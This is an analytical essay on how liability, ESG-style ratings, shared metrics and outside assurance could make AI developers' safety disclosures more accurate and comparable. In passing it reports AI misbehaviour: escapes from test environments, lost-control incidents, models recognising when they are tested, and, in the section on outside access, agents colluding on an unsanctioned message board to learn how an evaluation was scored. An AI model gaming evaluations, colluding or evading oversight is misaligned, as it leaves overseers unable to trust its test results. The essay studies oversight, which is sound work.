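| Practice | What an AI developer might do | Likely effect of liability for false statements |
|---|---|---|
| False claim | Deny any escapes from test environments although engineers recorded several | Discourages it, if someone can obtain the records |
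| Selective disclosure | Publish only the tests its model passed | Discourages it only where the omission makes the published results misleading |
| Vague commitment | Promise "appropriate safeguards" | Encourages it |
| Silence | Leave out the risk | Encourages it, unless the law requires an answer |

Research on investor lawsuits finds evidence that they can both discourage and encourage disclosure. Jonathan Rogers and Andrew Van Buskirk (2009) studied companies involved in 827 lawsuits over their disclosures and found that they gave investors less information afterwards. Joel Houston and colleagues (2019) studied court rulings that changed how easily investors could sue, and found that the number of earnings forecasts companies issued rose and fell with the threat of lawsuits. A likely explanation is that bad earnings come out within months anyway, so a company can reduce its liability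 by warning investors early.

A developer has less reason to warn early about harm to outsiders. If nobody can trace a fraud or a cyberattack to its model, it may face no consequences for staying silent. Anthropic's candid prospectus is only a partial exception, because investors could have sued over an omission.

Suppose a developer has measured how much its model helps amateurs plan a biological attack. Its lawyers estimate a 5% chance that the published figure will prove wrong and lead to $200 million in claims, an expected cost of $10 million. A sentence about "potential misuse" costs nothing. If the law punishes only false statements, the developer saves $10 million by being vague. If the law also requires the developer to publish the figure but fines it $1 million for leaving the figure out, it still saves $9 million by being vague.

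Lawmakers could raise the fine above $10 million or protect estimates that a developer makes honestly and with reasonable care. If that protection cut the chance of a successful claim from 5% to 0.1%, the expected cost of publishing would fall to $200,000, and even the $1 million fine would be enough. SB 53 already excuses reasonable statements made in good faith. Careless developers could try to claim the same protection, so any developer seeking it would have to keep records of how it reached its estimate.

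They could also restrict vague claims directly. A 2024 EU directive bans sellers from calling a product "eco-friendly" without recognised excellent environmental performance. It also bans promises about future environmental performance unless the company has a detailed public plan that an independent expert checks regularly. The directive does not cover claims that an AI model is safe, but a similar rule could require a developer that advertises safety to say which harms it means and how it tested for them.

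If European impact statements carried heavy liability today, developers would probably say less about the most disputed AI risks rather than report on them more accurately. The developer decides whether loss of control is material, and it would be hard to prove in court that such a judgement was knowingly false rather than mistaken. Liability would more likely improve the accuracy of required figures, such as the number of serious incidents in a year, because the developer could not omit them or replace them with a general phrase.

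EU law requires member states to make directors liable, at least to the company, for breaching their reporting duties, and lets each state decide whether anyone else can sue. If a state lets only the company sue, a town harmed by an AI-assisted attack could not sue the directors under those rules, even if their report had concealed the danger.

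## Studies of ratings and the problem of comparability

Even a reader who believes everything a developer publishes may be unable to tell whether the developer is safer than its rivals or than it was last year. Investors have the same difficulty with sustainability reports. Since the 1980s they have paid rating agencies to turn those reports and other information into ESG scores. The agencies often disagree about the same company, and researchers have explained much of the disagreement.

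### Six ratings of the same companies

*Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared the scores that six raters (KLD, Sustainalytics, Moody's ESG, S&P Global, Refinitiv and MSCI) gave to the same 924 companies in 2014. The correlation between two raters' scores ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relation. A company in Sustainalytics' top tenth could be below average on another rater's scale.

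Credit ratings from different agencies correlate at 0.99. Credit raters all estimate the chance that a borrower will default, and in time everyone finds out who defaulted. ESG raters have no such event to check their ratings against, and each has its own definition of good performance.

Berg and colleagues sorted the raters' 709 indicators into 64 categories, such as water, lobbying and product safety, to find out why the scores differ. Raters can differ in scope (which categories they include), measurement (which indicators they use for a category) and weight (how much each category counts). Measurement accounted for 56% of the disagreement, scope for 38% and weight for 6%.

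Two hypothetical companies, A and B, show how this can reverse a ranking. On a scale where 100 is best, A scores 60 for emissions and 20 for lobbying, while B scores 50 for emissions and 60 for lobbying. For labour practices, A scores 80 and B scores 60 if the indicator is staff turnover, but A scores 40 and B scores 70 if it is the number of employees' lawsuits. The first row of the table uses one rater's method, and each later row makes one more change until the last row matches another rater's method.

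| Method | A | B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| First rater: emissions and labour (staff turnover), weighted equally | 70 | 55 | A by 15 |
| Judge labour by lawsuits instead | 50 | 60 | B by 10 |
| Add lobbying, with all three weighted equally | 40 | 60 | B by 20 |
| Second rater: double the weight of labour | 40 | 62.5 | B by 22.5 |

Both raters have accurate data and defensible methods. The change of indicator alone put B ahead, and agreeing on weights would have made almost no difference.

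The split between measurement and scope is uncertain because it depends on the statistical method and on how Berg and colleagues grouped the indicators. When they used a second method, scope mattered as much as measurement, though weight stayed unimportant. But raters disagreed even about plain facts. Their scores for whether a company separates the jobs of chief executive and chair correlated at only 0.59.

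Some of the disagreement reflected the rater's general opinion of the company. A company that did well with a rater in one category tended to do well with that rater in the others. This "rater effect" explained about 15% of the variation in category scores. One possible reason is that analysts specialise in companies rather than subjects. An AI developer with a reputation for caution could benefit in the same way when experts grade it.

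### Why more disclosure can mean more disagreement

Making companies publish more may not bring their ESG ratings closer together. Dane Christensen, George Serafeim and Anywhere Sikochi found in *Why is Corporate Virtue in the Eye of the Beholder?* (2022) that raters disagreed more about companies that disclosed more, whereas disclosing more financial information usually reduces disagreement. The result held when the researchers followed the same company over time and when they compared companies before and after a country made ESG disclosure compulsory.

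If a company publishes nothing about accidents, raters have little information and may all give it a similar low or average score. If it publishes 12 accidents, each rater has to decide whether 12 is many. One may compare the figure with the industry average, another may compare it with the company's previous year, and a third may reward the company for being open. Raters can more easily agree that a safety policy exists. They disagreed more about outcomes, such as accidents, than about policies, and disclosure increased disagreement more for outcomes.

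This doesn't mean that secrecy is better. Agreement among people who have no information is worth little, and an outsider who knows that a company reported 12 accidents can at least ask about them. The study also looked at how much companies disclosed, so it doesn't show what happens when a law sets the unit and the benchmark as well. Raw counts from AI developers, such as the number of escapes from test environments, would probably lead experts to disagree more unless developers also reported how much they had tested.

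### Greenwashing by one rating and not by another

Disagreement among raters carries over into research that relies on their scores. Ashok Kumar and Sieradzki (2026), in *Same Firms, Different Verdicts*, measured greenwashing at 200 large European companies in energy, materials, industry and utilities, using data for 2023. They put disclosure and performance on a common scale within each sector and subtracted:

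*gap* = (disclosure score) − (emissions performance score)

A large positive gap means that a company's score is better than its emissions justify. The researchers first used the disclosure score from CDP, formerly the Carbon Disclosure Project, which grades companies' answers to a questionnaire. Then they replaced it with an environmental score from the data company LSEG and kept everything else the same.

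The two sets of gaps correlated at only 0.54. Since both used the same emissions figures, the two disclosure scores must have agreed even less. With CDP's grades, companies in a leading national share index such as the DAX 40 had clearly wider gaps than others (by 0.78 points, against a typical spread of 1.27). With LSEG's scores, the difference was only 0.02. A researcher using only CDP's grades would have concluded that prominent companies greenwash more, a pattern that did not appear with LSEG's scores.

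One result held on both measures. Companies that used more renewable energy had narrower gaps, which suggests that a physical quantity is a more reliable guide than a score.

The study's title slightly overstates its scope, since it tests which characteristics go with a wide gap but doesn't list the companies whose verdict changed. LSEG's score is also an outsider's assessment of environmental performance, not purely a measure of disclosure, so switching raters slightly changed what was being measured. Even so, anyone ranking AI developers by the gap between what they say and what they do should try more than one measure of what they say.

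### What a common unit took to build

Greenhouse gases are the best case for comparability, because a tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate whoever emits it. Other gases can be converted into it:

*total in CO₂ equivalent* = sum of (tonnes of each gas × its warming factor)

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change published its first warming factors in 1990. Companies then needed rules for deciding which emissions were theirs, and the World Resources Institute and the World Business Council for Sustainable Development provided them in the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, first published in 2001. The protocol separates a company's direct emissions (scope 1) from those of the energy it buys (scope 2) and those of its suppliers and customers (scope 3). Britain introduced a carbon-reporting mandate in 2013, 23 years after the first warming factors. According to Saeri and colleagues,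 a task force's recommendations in 2017 gave companies a common vocabulary for climate risk, which regulators later built into mandatory standards.

Emissions figures in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent still depend on choices of method. A tonne of methane counts as roughly 30 tonnes of carbon dioxide when warming is measured over 100 years, but more than 80 over 20 years. A company that draws power from a coal-heavy grid and buys renewable certificates can report almost no emissions from electricity by one accepted method and a large amount by another.

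Scope 3 data are weaker still. Timo Busch and colleagues found that commercial data providers' figures matched much better for scopes 1 and 2 than for scope 3, where companies and providers rely heavily on estimates. Ashok Kumar and Sieradzki left scope 3 out of their study for 2023 and think they probably underestimated greenwashing as a result.

Carbon accounting works worst downstream, which is where most of the harm an AI developer might contribute to would happen, through people who use its models. AI harms also have no common unit like the tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent, because no physical constant converts a fraud, a biased hiring decision and a small chance of catastrophe into one another.

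### Two indices of AI developers

Because there is no common unit, outsiders have built indices. Researchers at Stanford and other universities publish the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which uses 100 yes-or-no indicators to measure what a company discloses about its training data, its model, and the model's use. For the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, a panel of experts grades companies in six areas, including risk assessment, current harms, and plans for controlling much more capable AI.

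Each index had an edition in December 2025. The Future of Life Institute has since published a newer one, but comparing the two December editions is fairer because their assessments date from about the same time. Seven companies appeared in both.

| Developer | Transparency Index (out of 100) | Safety Index (grade points; A = 4.0) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 | 2.67 |
| Google | 41 | 2.08 |
| OpenAI | 35 | 2.31 |
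| DeepSeek | 32 | 1.02 |
| Meta | 31 | 1.10 |
| Alibaba | 26 | 0.98 |
| xAI | 14 | 1.17 |

The two rankings broadly agree, with a correlation of 0.71, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI take the first three places in both. That correlation is as high as the one between the closest pair of ESG raters, but with only seven companies, a single company can change it considerably. Leaving out xAI, which comes last for transparency and fourth for safety, raises it to 0.89. The bottom four companies on the Safety Index are within 0.2 points of one another, so their order means very little.

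The indices also do not independently confirm each other, because both draw on the same public documents and the Safety Index gives credit for sharing information. The study of promises to the White House, which also scored public evidence, put OpenAI slightly ahead of Anthropic.

The top of the Transparency Index shows how much openness and safety can differ. IBM led with 95 points, followed by Writer (72) and AI21 Labs (66), and the Safety Index covered none of them. These companies sell mainly to businesses and don't train the most capable models, so they have fewer dangerous test results to disclose and probably fewer secrets that rivals would want. IBM's score is evidence that it answers questions about its models, but doesn't show that they are twice as safe as Anthropic's.

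Comparisons between years are difficult too. The average transparency score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024 and then fell to 41 in 2025. Companies may have become more secretive, but the researchers also rewrote many indicators and added companies such as xAI and DeepSeek, which scored poorly.

### The same risk in two system cards

Two system cards from 2025 show why the developers' own test results are hard to compare directly, without the indices. Both concern the risk that a model could help somebody make a biological weapon, and in both cases the developer applied stricter safeguards as a precaution.

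In May 2025, Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 in a trial that gave small groups of people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Participants with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had the model scored 63%, about 2.5 times as much. In August 2025, OpenAI mainly reported the share of questions that GPT-5 answered correctly, such as questions about why a laboratory procedure had failed, and compared some of the results with scientists' scores.

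Both tests are reasonable, but they measure different things. The first measures how much a person improves with the model's help, which depends on who takes part and how well they use the model. The second measures what the model knows. A percentage of correct answers can't be converted into a ratio between two groups' results. A reader of the two cards could learn that neither company was willing to rule the danger out, but not which model was more dangerous. Berg and colleagues would call this a difference in measurement, which they found to be the largest source of disagreement among ESG raters.

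Developers can produce comparable results. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran some of its own safety tests on the other's public models. In one OpenAI test of whether models made up facts, Anthropic's models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions, while OpenAI's reasoning models declined far fewer and gave more false answers.

Everyone could now see that the models behaved differently, but not which behaviour was better. Suppose that, out of 100 questions, one model gets 20 right, gets 10 wrong and declines 70, while another gets 50 right, gets 40 wrong and declines 10. If each wrong answer cancels out one right answer, both score 10. If a wrong answer counts for more than a right one, as it might in medicine, the first model scores higher, and if it counts for less, the second does. Weights can decide the outcome when a score has only two or three parts, although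 they hardly affected ESG ratings, which average dozens of categories.

### Perplexity as a common yardstick

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity, a measure every developer already has, and use it to inform shared safety standards. Pachocki also published OpenAI's own figures, although they help competitors see where the company stands.

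Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the model gives a probability *p* to each token that actually comes next. Over *N* tokens:

*log-perplexity* = −(1/*N*) × sum of ln *p*

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one half scores 0.69, and a better model scores lower. Researchers also call this score the loss, and they measure it after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text.

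Pachocki proposed that developers agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross each one until they have better ways to understand and monitor their models. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes him as expecting further "transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, backed the proposal on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) points out that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

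One advantage of perplexity is that a developer can't report only the flattering part of it. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that perplexity has also remained a useful measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete.

But the published numbers are not yet in a common unit. Davidmanheim observes that Anthropic's software splits text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, and the sum in the formula is −120 for both. A developer that splits the passage into 150 tokens reports 0.80, while one that splits it into 200 reports 0.60. With a limit at 0.70, only the second would have to stop. Dividing by the number of letters instead of tokens would solve this. The numbers also depend on which text is used. Raschka (2026) reports in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that OpenAI measured its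 figures on computer code kept out of training. A model may predict code better than it predicts chemistry.

Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), in which he published Anthropic's own loss curve. He called loss an excellent research tool but argued that it has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports him as saying that readers can compare only the shapes of the two curves, not their heights, because each company uses its own data and units.

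His main objection is that perplexity leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models practise tasks and receive rewards. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 gives his figures in *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's measure of overall capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. He also argues that a company could adjust its training to raise its model's perplexity without weakening the model, at almost no cost. A limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misaligned behaviour.

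Kaplan works for a competitor, and the capability scores are Anthropic's own, but OpenAI's figures support him on the first point. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that they show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, though the later model was far more capable. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, studies models whose weights anyone can download and estimates that, at the same perplexity, they still gained capability about 52% as fast as the best open models did overall. Ivanov doubts that this can be assumed for the leading developers, but if it held for them, a cap on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress.

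Pachocki's and Kaplan's proposals are closer than they sound in the exchange. Pachocki wrote "and other measurements", and Kaplan would track loss together with overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Neither proposal would give an impact report the unit it lacks, because all these quantities describe what a model can do, and the harm also depends on the safeguards around the model, who can use it and what they do with it.

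### What lists, metrics and tags could repair

A standard list of risks, like the one Saeri and colleagues recommend, would address differences in scope. If every developer had to write something under "loss of control", even "not assessed", readers could see gaps they now have to find themselves. Scope accounted for 38% of the disagreement in ESG ratings, so a standard list would be worth having. But each developer could still choose its own test, and there would be no agreement on what to report under "concentration of power".

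Fixed metrics address the larger problem of measurement, but they become less useful as models improve. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. Understanding AI describes how companies stopped reporting MMLU results because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, which left scores little room to rise. Developers would also train for any safety test whose results they had to publish.

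Regulators could slow this down by keeping part of each test secret and by running the old and new versions on the same models for a while. Anthropic's capability score uses a statistical method that also relies on overlap between tests. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the method, it estimates how hard each test is and places models on one scale even if they were given different tests. Today's system cards often lack enough overlap to do this for the most serious risks.

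It would be a mistake to standardise the ratings as well. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) oppose a standard ESG rating because it would make an imperfect measure permanent and companies would learn to manipulate it. In another summary of *Aggregate Confusion*, Berg (2025) favours standard disclosures by companies but warns that regulating how raters interpret them could hinder innovation. For AI, this would mean requiring every developer to report the same raw facts: which version of a test it ran, how many attempts the model had, whether the safeguards were on, how often the model refused and how often it failed. Experts could still disagree about the rating, and readers could trace the disagreement to its source.

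Machine-readable tags, labels that let software find the same item in every report, would take the least effort of these measures and solve the least. They would help readers find information about AI in European reports, where companies put it under several different headings, but they would not make the results for Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 comparable. A shared tag for "biological risk" might mislead readers, because software would put 63% beside some other percentage and few readers would check what either number meant. The tag would have to identify the test and its conditions as well as the risk, so that software could avoid pairing results from different tests or conditions.

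## Studies of assurance and what auditors could check at an AI developer

Standard tests and tags would help readers compare two developers only if both ran the tests and reported the results honestly. European law therefore requires an outside assurer to check sustainability reports. The best experiment on outside checks took place among polluting factories in India. Auditors often reported false results when the factories chose and paid them, and became far more honest when somebody else did. At an AI developer, an assurer could check whether the company ran the tests it reported, but could not yet vouch that the company's models are safe.

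### What an assurer does

Before accepting the work, the assurer confirms that it is independent of the company and that suitable criteria exist, meaning rules for judging the report. For a CSRD report, these are the ESRS. The assurer then studies how the company collects its information and where the report is most likely to be wrong. If a company reports 12 accidents, for example, the assurer might ask whether managers' bonuses depend on a low number and whether small sites send in their records.

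The assurer gathers evidence on these weak points by questioning staff, comparing figures with earlier years and inspecting documents. It asks the company to correct any errors, judges whether any left uncorrected could change a reader's decision, and then publishes a conclusion. It can qualify the conclusion if one part of the report is wrong, give an adverse conclusion if the report as a whole is misleading, or decline to conclude if it couldn't get enough evidence.

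The international standard for this work is ISSA 5000, which the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) approved on 20 September 2024 (DRSC, 2024). The IAASB designed it for any assurance practitioner, including non-accountants (EFAA, *IAASB Outreach on Standard for Sustainability Reporting Assurance*). A firm of AI specialists could therefore use it, although each EU member state decides whether firms other than auditors may assure CSRD reports.

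European law also requires the assurer to cover how the company identified what to report. The assurer checks that the company carried out its materiality assessment as the ESRS require and described it accurately, but does not repeat the assessment. If a developer considered loss of control, judged the risk immaterial and documented its reasons, it could receive a clean conclusion even if many experts would disagree.

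### Limited and reasonable assurance

The IAASB's *Sustainability Assurance Illustrative Reports* (2025) shows the difference between the two levels in its model wording. In a limited assurance report, the assurer writes that "nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe" that the company's report is not fairly presented. In a reasonable assurance report, the assurer gives the opinion that the company's report "is fairly presented, in all material respects". A reader of the limited assurance report can't tell whether the company's report had no material problems or the assurer did too little checking to find them.

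For limited assurance, the assurer mostly asks questions and looks for figures that seem odd. For reasonable assurance, it also tests the company's controls and traces samples back to the original records. When the assurer looks for possible errors in a limited engagement, it considers each disclosure as a whole, such as a reported total of 12 accidents. For reasonable assurance, it considers the separate claims within that disclosure: that the 12 accidents happened, that there were no others, and that they belong to this year.

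This difference could matter a great deal for AI incidents, such as OpenAI's disputed count of 27 cases of lost control. For limited assurance, an assurer might only ask the safety team how it counts incidents and compare the answer with last year's. For reasonable assurance, the assurer would sample the test logs and check that the total included every incident in them, which would be much more likely to reveal an undercount.

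Neither level of assurance guarantees that a report is true. The IAASB warns in both of its model assurance reports that fraud is harder to detect than error, because people may collude, forge documents or deliberately leave things out. It also addresses both model assurance reports to the company's shareholders, though an assurer may choose another addressee.

### European law keeps the lighter check

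The CSRD originally required limited assurance and planned a later move to reasonable assurance. Omnibus I removed the planned move. The Commission said this keeps the requirement proportionate while still subjecting reports to independent scrutiny, according to Sustainability Online's *European Commission opens consultation on sustainability reporting assurance standards* (2026). A company may still buy reasonable assurance.

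The EU does not yet have a common standard even for limited assurance. The Commission's original deadline was 1 October 2026, and member states could use their own standards in the meantime, according to Better Regulation's *Article 26a Assurance standards for sustainability reporting*. The new deadline is July 2027, according to To Vima's *EU officially changes sustainability reporting and due diligence rules*. The Commission's consultation on draft standards runs from 12 November 2026 to 18 January 2027 (The Brussels Times, *Corporate sustainability reports face scrutiny as EU drafts oversight standards*, 2026).

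The draft adapts an international standard, ISSA 5000, on the advice of Europe's audit regulators. In a March 2024 letter, the European Commission (2024) had asked those regulators for additions where the standard did not properly cover something EU law requires, and for deletions where it contradicted EU law or dealt only with reasonable assurance.

American developers may face an even weaker check. Article 40a requires a report on a non-EU group to come with an assurer's opinion, but if the parent does not supply one, its European subsidiary publishes a statement saying so.

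### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. To guard against dishonesty, the state required auditors to renew their certification every two years, barred them from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could revoke their certification for false reports.

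Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system in 2009 and 2010. Working with the state regulator, they took 473 plants, most of them textile factories, and randomly placed about half in the new system. It made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- The auditor received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900) from a central pool.
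- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to measure a random 20% of the readings again.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closest to the repeat measurements earned up to 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

Plants outside the new system paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit. The researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant cost around 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

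The colleges also measured pollution at plants under the old system, so the researchers could compare auditors' reports with an independent measurement in both groups. Auditors under the old system reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit for airborne particles, but the colleges found that 59% were above it. Many of the false reports gave readings just below the limit, where they would look plausible.

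| Measure | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Particle readings that auditors reported just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Particle readings just below the limit when colleges measured again | 19% | 14% |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | about 5% |

The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly under the new one. The improvement therefore came largely from the terms on which firms worked, rather than from better firms joining the scheme.

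About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system also polluted less than plants in the old one, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The reduction was mainly in water pollution, with no clear change in air pollution. Part of the difference came from a few very high readings at plants in the old system. When the researchers capped extreme readings, the estimate fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

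The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants seem to have made most of the cuts. They had the most to fear from an honest audit: when the regulator found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities in over 70% of cases, compared with under 10% for readings less than one and a half times the limit. Honest auditing probably reduced pollution because the regulator was willing to act on the results, whereas readers of a CSRD report cannot impose such penalties.

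Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so they could not say how much each contributed. But reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus had its own effect. The trial lasted only two years, and the colleges might have started colluding with auditors in a longer one. The researchers tentatively put the benefits at $7,300 per plant and the costs at $1,300.

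The results suggest that the CSRD could have the same problem, because companies under it also select and pay their assurers. Large accounting firms have more valuable reputations to protect than Gujarat's small audit firms did, so they have more reason to be honest. But the problem is not limited to India. Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill (2016) studied nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at suppliers to global brands and found that auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid than when the buyer did. The factories were not randomly assigned to a payer, so part of the difference may be because factories that paid for their own audits had fewer violations.

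In a more extreme case, the German testing company TÜV Süd certified Vale's dam in Brazil as stable in 2018, months before it collapsed. The SEC alleged that Vale had manipulated safety audits and obtained fraudulent certificates.

### Accuracy and credibility

Studies of sustainability assurance seldom have repeat measurements like the colleges', so they look for indirect signs of accuracy. Robyn Moroney, Carolyn Windsor and Yong Ting Aw (2012) compared Australian companies and found that those with assurance published better environmental disclosures, whether an accountant or a consultant had checked them. They gave higher quality scores to more detailed and complete reporting, which can still be inaccurate.

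Brian Ballou and colleagues (2018) studied how often companies corrected figures from earlier sustainability reports. Companies with assurance made more corrections, probably because assurers find mistakes that would otherwise go unnoticed, though companies with messy data might also be more likely to hire an assurer. In both studies, companies mostly chose whether to buy assurance, and a careful company may produce accurate reports with or without it.

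There is a better natural experiment on the effect of checking the auditors themselves. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects firms that audit companies listed in the United States, but some foreign governments did not let its inspectors in. Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) found that foreign auditors whom the board could inspect were more willing to report bad news, such as doubts about whether a client would survive. These were financial audits, which have long-established rules for what counts as an error.

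Experiments have usually tested whether readers trust assured reports more, and readers generally do. Kristy Hodge, Nava Subramaniam and Jenny Stewart (2009) gave business students sustainability reports with and without assurance, and the students considered the assured ones more reliable. They were most confident when a leading accounting firm had given reasonable assurance. Mandy Cheng, Wendy Green and John Ko (2015) found that assurance made participants more willing to invest, especially when the information was relevant to the company's strategy.

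These experiments measure how credible readers find a report, and a worthless check could impress readers as much as a rigorous one. Before the Gujarat trial, someone who trusted the auditors' reports would have wrongly believed that nearly every plant complied with the particle limit. If assurance made the public trust an AI developer's report without making the report more accurate, people would be worse off than if they had remained sceptical.

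### Three claims an assurer could examine

An assurer could be asked to check that a frontier developer followed a process, that it ran a test as described, or that the risk from its models is low.

| Claim | What the assurer would examine | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "We followed our safety framework before release" | Dated records, approvals, staff interviews | The framework may be too weak |
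| "Our model failed 2% of these tests" | Logs, model version, settings, a rerun of the test | The test may not resemble real use |
| "The risk of catastrophe is very low" | The argument, the evidence for it and the evidence against it | Nobody can observe the true probability |

Auditors already check companies' internal controls. Many software companies buy SOC 2 reports, in which an accountant examines their information security controls. The more demanding version tests whether those controls worked over a period of months. An assurer could similarly check whether an AI developer restricted access to its model weights, or whether the people responsible for safety approved a model before its release. This evidence would also help California enforce SB 53.

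An assurer could check reported tests by rerunning some of them, as was done with measurements in Gujarat. Suppose a developer publishes 200 test results and the assurer reruns 40 of the tests, chosen at random. If the developer misreported ten results, the assurer has about a 90% chance of picking at least one. If it misreported only one, the chance is 20%, and that one might be the test for biological weapons. The assurer should therefore always rerun the tests for the most serious risks and choose the rest at random.

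The assurer would also need to look for tests that the developer ran but did not publish. If a developer tries five versions of a test and reports the one with the best result, rerunning that version will confirm the published figure, but only the full logs would show the other four.

An accurate test result is still limited evidence about danger. If a model has a chance *p* of failing on each run, its chance of completing *n* independent runs without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. After 10,000 runs without a failure, the assurer could therefore be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. If customers made 100 million similar requests a day, that result would be consistent with up to about 30,000 failures a day.

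That calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests and in use. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) indicates that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, which makes good behaviour in tests weaker evidence of good behaviour in use.

A developer's claim that risk is low is a forecast, and assurers have an established way to handle forecasts. The IAASB's model reports include a climate transition plan based on assumptions about events that may never happen. The assurer draws attention to this uncertainty, warns readers not to use the plan for other purposes, and does not vouch that the company will reach its targets. Likewise, an assurer could conclude that a developer disclosed its assumptions and did not ignore contrary evidence, without concluding that a catastrophe is unlikely.

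METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's pilot risk report of October 2025. It agreed with the overall conclusion but disputed some of the arguments for it. A review like this is more useful to the public than an auditor's one-sentence clean conclusion, because readers can see where the reviewer was not persuaded.

### Outside access today

The EU's code of practice asks signatories to have independent evaluators test their most capable models, in addition to the company's own tests. A developer can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if the developer searches for qualified evaluators and can't find any. SB 53 does not require developers to use outside evaluators, and legislators removed a requirement for independent audits before passing it.

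Most outside assessments depend on the developer's consent. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), developers usually grant access through individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. They can also influence when an assessment takes place, what it covers and whether the results are published. Even an evaluator that takes no money from the developer may worry that it will be denied access to the next model if it publishes an embarrassing result.

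METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows what access can reveal. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026), METR found that about 1,200 of OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored, and less to steal the answers. Hugging Face could have found traces of the intrusion in its own systems, but those traces would not have shown what the agents were trying to do or how many other agents had been in contact.

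The agents' goal affects what the developer should fix. If the agents had only been trying to get the answers, OpenAI could have concentrated on protecting the answer key. Agents that are trying to find out how they are scored may look anywhere, including in places the developer has not thought to protect.

But METR was investigating an event that was already public. An assurer would have to find events the company had missed or hidden, across a year and many models. California's law also did not oblige OpenAI to admit outside investigators, and a developer in a less public scandal might well refuse.

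### Four levels of AI assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing*, written by researchers at more than 20 organisations, proposes regular audits based on secure access to confidential information. Auditors would check a developer's claims and judge its practices against regulations and industry best practice. They would examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally.

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels. At the first, which they describe as the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mainly comment on a particular system. At the second, auditors see more confidential information, rely less on the company's word and assess risks across the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for frontier AI generally and want the leading developers to reach the second soon.

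The third and fourth levels are not yet feasible. At the fourth, auditors could rule out that the developer had deceived them about anything important. Financial auditors don't promise that much even with reasonable assurance, and it would require new technical methods, such as ways to verify how a company used its computing power.

Readers could see from the levels how much an auditor had to take on trust, which the terms "limited" and "reasonable" assurance indicate only roughly. In a system card, "independent evaluation" might mean that an outsider spent a week prompting the public model or that a team spent months reading internal records. Readers could tell these apart if the level were stated and somebody stopped auditors from exaggerating it.

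Brundage and colleagues also want each finding to expire when the facts behind it change. Under their proposal, a new model or a serious incident would prompt another review, and software would monitor for smaller changes in between. An annual CSRD report does not expire this way, and a developer might have replaced all the models in it by the time it was published.

The proposed audits would cover misuse, unintended behaviour by models, information security, and social effects such as addiction to AI. The examples do not include job losses or the concentration of power. Such audits could make a developer's safety claims more reliable but still leave out some of the harms that an impact test is meant to cover.

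### Who would do the work, and by what rules

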